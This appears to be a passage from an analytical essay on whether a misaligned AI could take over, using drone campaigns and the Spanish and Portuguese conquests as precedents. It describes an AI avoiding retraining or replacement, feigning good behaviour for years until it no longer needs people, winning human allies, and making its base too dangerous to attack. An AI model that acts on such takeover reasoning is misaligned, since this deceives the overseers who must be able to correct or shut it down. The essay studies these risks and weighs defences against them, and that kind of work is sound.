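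The drone campaigns only partly resemble a takeover. In Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, the United States was trying to kill particular people in places it didn't govern. A ruler needs millions of people to work, pay taxes and obey, and rarely has to locate one person in hiding.

This could make control harder than the drone record suggests. In Afghanistan the Americans had drones, nearby airfields, an army and a friendly government, and that government still fell. Years of killing insurgents from the air had not produced a state that could survive without American troops. Al-Qaeda's letters describe its struggle to replace its leaders, but nothing in them suggests that the strikes made anyone in Waziristan obey Washington.

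Control could also be easier in one respect. People who want to keep a job, an income or a position have a reason to come forward and cooperate with whoever is in charge, so a ruler who can offer these things doesn't need to hunt them down one at a time.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) is the best-known attempt to draw lessons for AI from conquests. In the early 16th century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with small Spanish forces, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Afonso usually had about 1,000 European soldiers and faced larger forces, yet he had largely carried out his plan by 1513.

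In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had written about the conquistadors to challenge a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a conqueror must be stronger than everyone it defeats put together. He writes that he isn't a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

The conquistadors' conquests don't support purely remote conquest either, because the conquistadors were there in person, with ships, horses and swords. Afonso also had reinforcements from home. In Boulding's terms, he overcame the distance from Portugal by capturing forward bases. A drone can't do this, because it can destroy a harbour's defences but can't occupy the harbour.

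But the conquests are a serious problem for the claim that people who supply an attacker can stop it. Local allies made up nearly all of Cortés's army. They could have abandoned him, and without them he would almost certainly have lost. But they had good reasons to fight the Aztecs and presumably didn't foresee how Spanish rule would turn out. An AI that offered one country an advantage over its rival might find allies for similar reasons. Pakistan secretly helped the CIA because the two shared some enemies, though they disagreed about much else.

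An AI might not need to control a country, at least at first. Karnofsky suggests that its headquarters could become dangerous enough, and gain enough human allies, that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states. This would require much less than hunting people or ruling them. The Iran war partly supports the idea, since a much weaker country was still shooting down American aircraft after months of bombing. But the United States attacked Iran anyway, so being dangerous to attack does not reliably prevent an attack.

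### Whether people would use their power in time

Even if a misaligned AI depended on people in all of these ways, those people would still have to notice the danger, agree on a response and accept the resulting losses. Pakistan's government objected to the drone strikes for years and could stop them only for weeks or months at a time. A state that cut off an AI might lose services its economy relied on.

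An AI that depended on people would have a reason to cooperate for as long as it needed them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of success. If he is right, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. But waiting would be risky for the AI, because its developers might detect its aims, retrain it or replace it with another model.

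He also doubts that keeping AI scarce would solve the problem. If people ran human-level AI on only a small share of the world's computers, the rest would still be available to anyone who could rent or break into them. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." This is a good objection to relying on a shortage of AI, but it is less persuasive about physical force, since renting more computers doesn't provide more maintainers.

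At present, an AI would face obstacles well beyond maintenance and fuel. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, according to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Of these, only access to real-world systems corresponds closely to a drone campaign's need for bases and machines. Axios also reports that AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways people did not intend.

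What people build will partly determine how long the physical limits last. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, setting minimum security standards, banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, and favouring specialised machines over general ones. A robot that can only clean floors, for example, can't maintain other robots. Vermeer and colleagues also admit that nearly all broad restrictions, and perhaps all, would harm a country's economic competitiveness.

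Karnofsky thinks that, by default, companies will run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and will eventually connect many of them to cars, robots and perhaps weapons. In that case, customers would pay for the machines, and ordinary technicians would maintain them until other machines could do the repairs.
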